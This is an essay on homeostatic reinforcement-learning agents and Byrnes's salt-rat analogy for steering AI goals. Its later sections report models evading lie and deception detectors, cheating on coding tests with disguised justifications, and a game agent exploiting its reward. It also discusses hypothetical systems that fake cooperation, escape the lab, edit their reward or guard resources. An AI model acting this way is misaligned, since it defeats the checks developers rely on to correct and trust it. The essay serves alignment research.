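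### What homeostatic agents have done

Several groups have built agents that must keep simulated internal levels close to a set point. This work is more concrete than broad proposals such as *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026), which offers internal-state variables as conceptual motivation for AI rather than a blueprint.

*Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that moves around a simulated plane with several resources at fixed points. Its drive function is built in, but it learns how its body and surroundings respond to its actions and how much deviation to expect after each situation. After training, the expected deviation was lower near whichever resource the agent lacked.

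In *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)*, Laurencon, Bhargava and colleagues (2024) ran a simpler version with two resources, with set points of 1 and 2, for 6,000 to 14,000 steps. The agent learned to go directly to the resources and keep both levels close to their set points. The paper includes no comparison with another algorithm, so the result shows that the method can work but not that it works better than others.

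This agent evaluates the next moment with a fixed, built-in drive function and everything after that with a learned estimate. A new need could therefore affect its choice immediately if a resource was within reach, but perhaps not if the resource was across the plane. The experiment could not test this, because the agent started with low levels of both resources and learned about them in that state.

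*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) shows that information about a need is not enough to make an agent act on it. In one experiment, an agent could fetch food from one end of a row of five positions and either eat it or carry it to a partner trapped at the other end. The episode ended if either ran too low on energy or took in too much. When the agent could only observe signs of its partner's energy level, the pair lasted about 350 steps on average. When it could not observe these signs but its partner's deficit added to its own drive, at half weight, they lasted about 2,150. With both, they lasted between 2,600 and 2,800.

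In the last two cases, the agent first learned how its own energy level affected its outward expression, then used that relationship to infer its partner's level. This illustrates how a learned prediction can provide the input to a fixed evaluation. But energy was running low throughout training, so the agents had many chances to learn the value of food.

The agent in *Interoceptive Attention as Dynamic Homeostatic Prioritization in a Foraging Agent* (Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the design with labelled predictors. It has a fixed preference for full stores and plans three steps ahead on a 6 × 6 grid with food and water. It has to survive for 60 steps with unreliable readings of its own hunger and thirst. When every reading was correct 65% of the time, it survived in 19.9% of trials. When it could make the reading for its most urgent need 90% accurate, at the cost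 of the others, survival rose to 41.4%. It survived less often when it improved the reading for its least urgent need than when it spread accuracy evenly. Even a planner with a correct model of the environment survived only about 66% of the time.

One could adapt this agent to the salt test by keeping its water store full during training. But the agent also has to learn what its internal readings mean, and a store that was always full would never give it a low reading to learn from. The fixed evaluator therefore needs a reliable built-in signal of the need as well as a formula.

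*Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (Naderi, Akherati and Chen, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence about cached values with internal inputs. The researchers trained an agent for 10 billion steps in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of the video game Minecraft. The agent receives 1 point the first time it completes each of 22 tasks. It also gains 0.1 points when its health rises and loses 0.1 when its health falls. Health falls when food, water or energy runs out.

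Naderi and colleagues then edited thousands of game situations and recorded how the network's estimate of value changed. For instance, they removed all visible water and varied the agent's health and water level. Visible water added the most value when both levels were low in 82% of cases, and the figure for food was 83%. If the network had ignored both levels, this would have happened at most about a quarter of the time. Ordinary value learning can therefore make an outcome's value depend on a need, but this agent had experienced these shortages many times in training.

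The same agent's behavior also depended heavily on the choice of reward. In 69% of test episodes it walked into lava, which ended the game and so avoided the small losses that come with declining health. The network had learned when water was useful, but the reward gave the agent little reason to stay alive once it had completed most of the tasks. Adding a penalty of −2 for death stopped it from walking into lava.

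Yoshida and colleagues report that other homeostatic agents have learned from camera images and that some have controlled physical robots. They also describe an agent by Zack Dulberg and colleagues that has a separate learner for each need, a design that improved efficiency in complex environments. None of the experiments described here tested a need that was absent from training, and no other published study seems to have done so. The experiments show that agents can learn to look after a simulated body, but not that they can satisfy a new need for the first time using what they learned before it arose.

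### How language models receive rewards

Large language models first learn to predict the next piece of text. Developers then usually train them further with reinforcement learning. People or other models rate the answers, or a program checks whether a mathematical answer is correct or code passes its tests. This training makes highly rated answers more likely. Once the model is in use, the reward normally affects its answers only through what training changed. In this respect, a language model is more like an agent with cached values than one with a fixed evaluator.

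A language model's behaviour is far more flexible than a single cached number would allow. If a user writes that a character urgently needs salt, the model can immediately infer that the character should go to the salt lever. But its training text contains a great deal about salt and the effects of lacking it, so the need was already covered in training. The model also has no sodium store of its own.

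A developer could give an agent built on a language model a store, such as battery charge, and an evaluator, such as a fixed formula that scores each plan by its predicted effect on the charge. This would be fairly easy because a meter can measure the actual charge, and those readings can be used to train the agent's predictions. Doing the same for honesty or helpfulness would be much harder because no simple sensor can measure them.

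## Would such a design control what an AI system wants?

A fixed evaluator could make an artificial agent seek salt the first time it needs some, because salt is easy to measure. AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, need the same kind of control over goals such as honesty. Byrnes first wrote about the salt rats with this problem in mind, and in *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* he still says he studies motivation in order to control future AI systems.

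### The 2020 post and the replies to it

In *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats* (2020), Byrnes presented the experiment as a solved case of the "inner alignment problem", the problem of making sure that an agent actually pursues the goal its programmer chose. The rats sought salt when short of sodium, although none of them had been in that state before. Byrnes proposed that a simple innate circuit rewards the cortex when the body lacks salt and the cortex imagines its taste. A developer might likewise write a small program that steers a learner whose thoughts are too complicated to specify in advance.

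He considered three ways the circuit could detect such a thought. First, the cortex might have a built-in output for its prediction of any sensory input. Second, the cortex might be rewarded for sending a signal down a special line whenever the rat tastes salt, and so learn to send it when the rat thinks of salt. He worried that the cortex would learn to send this signal whenever the body needed salt, whatever the rat was thinking about, because that would also be rewarded. Third, a separate predictor might learn which cortical activity comes before the taste of salt. He preferred this version and later developed it.

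Readers pointed out that a rat rewarded for thinking about salt could get the reward by daydreaming. Byrnes then proposed that the reward follows changes in how strongly the rat expects salt. If the expectation rises from 0 to 0.4 when the idea occurs to the rat, and to 0.9 when the idea becomes a plan, the rewards are 0.4 and 0.5. If the rat then drops the plan, the expectation falls back to 0 and the reward is −0.9, so the rewards from a daydream add up to zero.

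Another reader argued that an ordinary planning program would pass the salt test if it could apply its reward function to imagined situations. Byrnes agreed, but doubted that a brain can do this, because its real reward depends on hormones, large circuits and thousands of pain receptors, which it cannot run on an imagined situation.

The best-known reply came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent writer on the dangers of advanced AI. He objected to the claim that the genome had installed a goal. Natural selection favoured only inclusive genetic fitness, roughly how well an animal's genes spread through its own offspring and those of its relatives. Rats have no concept of fitness, but they do have complicated machinery that makes certain imagined states attractive. Yudkowsky thought people see this as a simple goal only because they share the machinery.

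Byrnes answered that he meant a different comparison, set out in *Mesa-Optimizers vs "Steered Optimizers"* (2020). Yudkowsky's objection applies to developers who search blindly for a whole mind, as evolution did. Byrnes expects developers to write the learning algorithm themselves and then the circuits that steer it, which would put them in the position of the genes.

This is a good answer about how developers might work, but it doesn't fully meet the objection. Each rat needed salt for the first time, but its ancestors had needed it before, and many animals with worse circuits presumably died as those circuits evolved. Developers would have to get a steering program right for situations that no earlier system has been through.

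Byrnes published a list of corrections to the post in 2022, and in 2024 he marked it as deprecated, saying it had "kernels of truth" but many mistakes. He refers readers instead to *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, which also covers the thirsty rats that worked no more often for sugar water than for food pellets. The rats' innate response to thirst did not affect which action they chose, which makes the lesson for AI less encouraging. If Byrnes is right that visceral predictions fade over delays and extra steps, an innate circuit has the least direct control over long plans, which worry alignment researchers most.

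### How salt differs from a supervisor's wishes

The tongue has a dedicated salt sensor, which gives the predictor a signal of whether salt arrived. Even this sensor responds to lithium as if it were sodium, and no comparable sensor exists for what the supervisor wants.

Some cases fall in between. In the discussion under the 2020 post, Byrnes suggested that the brain has no simple sensor for an attractive partner and has to estimate attractiveness from innate cues of sight, sound, smell and touch. Developers could similarly combine several rough signs of honesty. But a human rating records whether the answer looked honest to the rater. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes points out that a negative reward for lying looks the same as a negative reward for getting caught lying, and he expects a capable AI system to learn to avoid getting caught.

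The salt predictor's task is also easy because a rat does little to deceive it. Byrnes describes a mild form of deception in people. He cannot salivate at will, but he can salivate a little by vividly imagining a salty cracker. Each time he does this without eating, the predictor is corrected and becomes harder to fool. He allows that the part of the brain that imagines things may still be able to fool the predictor in the long run. Approval may be an example, since he thinks people get a faint reward, perhaps 10,000 times a day, from picturing how they look to absent friends.

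A planner can exploit a predictor's mistakes just by choosing the plan with the highest score. Suppose many plans are all worth 0, and the predictor's scores for them contain independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest score will average about 1.5 among 10 plans, 3.2 among 1,000, and 4.9 among a million. So a predictor that is accurate enough for a rat could be too inaccurate for a planner that considers far more plans.

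Corrections also have to arrive in time. A rat that expects salt and gets none finds out in seconds, and the mistake does it little harm. *Reward Function Design* gives the example of an AI system that plans to copy itself out of the laboratory or to edit its own reward function. Once such a plan had succeeded, it would be too late to correct the predictor.

People resist their own reward signals in a similar way. Many avoid addictive drugs that they would find rewarding, because they don't want to become addicted. Some people with an addiction take medicine that makes alcohol unpleasant or blocks the effect of opioids. We approve of this, but a developer who relied on a reward function to control an AI system would not want the system to do the same.

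### Rewarding a system for its own thoughts

Byrnes calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on outward behaviour and the state of the world. Nearly all reward functions in the research literature are of this kind. He thinks they will eventually produce AI systems that pretend to cooperate, because such functions don't detect misbehaviour that is hidden well enough.

He explains the alternative using the example of a spider. Genes can build a circuit that detects a large spider in view, but not one that directly detects a spider the animal believes is nearby. If the animal were punished only for seeing the spider, it could feel better by closing its eyes. A learned predictor between the thought and the innate circuit solves this, because believing a spider is there resembles seeing one closely enough to trigger the same reaction. In an AI system, a predictor of this kind might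 respond to the system's own knowledge that it was lying.

The standard objection is that training can change the thoughts the predictor reads without changing the behaviour. Suppose a language model's internal activity is (3, 0) when it is about to deceive, and a detector measures one direction of that activity, the first number. If training adjusts the activity directly to lower this reading, the model could stop deceiving, or it could represent the same intention as (0, 3). The reading would then be 0, but later parts of the model could still use the intention.

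*In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (Byrnes, February 2026) quotes Yudkowsky's short version from 2022: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." Zvi Mowshowitz calls this kind of training "the most forbidden technique" because it would spoil the tool developers need to find out what the system is doing. Byrnes agrees with both of them about straightforward versions of it in language models. The same argument applies to a model's chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes out before it answers. OpenAI says in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) that it hides the chain of thought from automated graders.

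Others want to study the technique before ruling it out. *Intentional design*, by Goodfire, a company that develops tools for reading models' internal activity, argues that developers now train a model, test it and start again, with no way to steer during training. Goodfire believes that readings of the model could provide this control, though it has a commercial interest in the idea. *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* asks whether the company is managing the risks, and a reply to the post warns that the pressure of training moves into the parts of the model that nobody understands. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* expresses uncertainty about whether using the method in the most advanced models would do more good than harm, and argues that this uncertainty is a reason to research it.

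Experiments so far have had mixed results. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors Can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Chris Cundy and Adam Gleave (2025) used a lie detector, which reads a language model's internal activity, to help label answers for training. When the training method let models try out new answers as they learned, some models came to evade the detector and deceived more than 85% of the time. Models trained this way became honest if the detector caught enough lies or if a penalty kept them close to the original model. Training on a fixed set of answers kept deception below 25% at realistic levels of detector accuracy.

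*The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026) trained models on programming tasks where they could cheat by hard-coding the expected results, and used a deception detector's reading as a penalty in the reward. Some models learned to cheat and add a justification that did not set off the detector. Their internal activity also drifted away from what the detector had learned to recognise, but this happened even without the penalty. Combining a large penalty with a strong limit on how far training could change the model could produce honest models.

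A reader of Byrnes's 2026 post mentions a more favourable result, in which researchers trained a language model together with a detector for facts it made up. The model became more cautious in its claims, although nothing else in the training taught it to. But the detector was also learning, so this is weaker evidence about using a fixed detector as a reward.

These results count against the claim that such training always teaches a model to hide. They also show that success depends on an accurate detector and on limiting how much the model can change. Both conditions may be harder to meet with a more capable system, which can find more ways around a detector and may need more training to learn its task.

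### Keeping beliefs apart from desires

Byrnes thinks that the brain avoids the most direct form of the problem because it stores beliefs and desires in different places and trains them with different signals. In his simplified picture, a thought is a list of active beliefs, b₁, b₂ and so on, and its attractiveness is a weighted sum:

desire = w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + …

Rewards change the weights on beliefs, while prediction errors change the beliefs themselves. If an innate circuit reads the belief "my friend is suffering" and sends a negative reward, the weight on that belief falls, but the reward does not directly change the belief that the circuit reads.

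An artificial agent has a similar separation by design if it has a world model trained without reward, labelled predictors and a fixed evaluator. Language models lack this separation, which Byrnes considers a huge difference between them and brains. A commenter on his post suggests applying rewards based on internal readings only to the parts of a model that hold its desires, but adds that such parts may not exist.

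The separation also leaves indirect routes to deception, as Byrnes noted in a correction a few days after publishing the post. Suppose an agent already has two plans for deceiving its developers, and only the first sets off the alarm. The reward would not create the second plan, but if the agent happened to try it, training would make the agent repeat it. An agent could also develop such a plan gradually if partial versions of it earned some reward.

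Attention can also keep a circuit from responding to an accurate belief, because the circuit can only react to a belief that is active. Byrnes conjectures that some autistic adults find their innate reactions to other people overwhelming and learned in childhood to turn their attention away from whatever triggers them, for instance by avoiding eye contact. In his account, they can still understand perfectly well that someone is angry, but that belief may no longer trigger the innate reaction.

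Stopping the training of desires early would leave an agent less time to discover such routes. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes calls this "under-sculpting" and thinks it could help. With too much training, desires fit the reward function so closely that they reproduce its mistakes. An agent rewarded for human approval might then take people's families hostage to get it. If training stops too soon, the agent's desires depend on the order in which it learned things, and it may extend them to new situations in unexpected ways. Byrnes offers no solution to this dilemma.

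### Would needs that can be satisfied be safer?

A rat stops looking for salt once it has had enough, and this feature of salt appetite looks attractive for AI. An agent that tries to collect as much of something as possible always has a reason to take more, whereas a homeostatic agent loses reward if it overshoots its set points. Laurencon and colleagues' homeostatic agents learned to stay close to their set points, which is some evidence that the idea works in a small, simple world.

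A comment under *Reward Function Design* proposes a related solution, which is to pass the AI system's existing reward through a formula that makes the system averse to risk. In its usual form, the formula is

u = 1 − e^(−αw)

where w is the original reward and α, a positive number, sets the aversion to risk. However large w becomes, u never exceeds 1. If α is 1 and the system can be sure of a w of 5, then u is already about 0.993. An attempt to seize far more, with a u of 0 if it failed, would be worth making only if the chance of success were above 99.3%. This is a good reason for such a system to avoid reckless gambles, but a much weaker one if it is almost certain to succeed. The commenter also argues that the formula makes reward hacking easy to prevent because people can verify it. They can verify the formula, but w may still be a bad measure of what they want.

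Satisfying a need also doesn't remove the reason to protect future supplies. Suppose an agent is at its set point, and its drive is the squared distance from that point. Each day there is a 1% chance of a power cut that would leave the agent 10 units short for that day. The expected drive is then 0.01 × 100 = 1 per day. By Keramati and Gutkin's result, preventing the power cuts would raise the agent's total discounted reward by 1, whatever the discount factor. Even if the risk were reduced to one in a million, the agent would still gain a little by reducing it further. The agent would stop consuming electricity when it had enough, but it could go on guarding the power station as long as the remaining risk outweighed the effort.

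Two of Byrnes's arguments in *Reward Function Design* add to this doubt. He expects powerful AI systems to have preferences about the distant future, and such a system would take precautions of this kind. A reward calculated from a battery meter is also "behaviorist" in his sense, so it would not discourage the system from secretly charging its battery in ways its developers had forbidden. An agent that responded only to its present needs, as rats probably do with salt, would be less dangerous but of little use for long projects.

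Byrnes looks for an answer in human social instincts instead, because people often care about how they reach a goal as well as about reaching it. He sketches an AI system that scores each plan twice, on how well it achieves the task and on how well it fits the idea that "the humans will remain in control". A plan to take control now and hand it back later would do badly on the second score. But a predictor would have to learn to recognise human control, and no sensor can supply the labels needed to train it. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, he writes that there is still no good solution, and that researchers think too narrowly about what a reward function could be.
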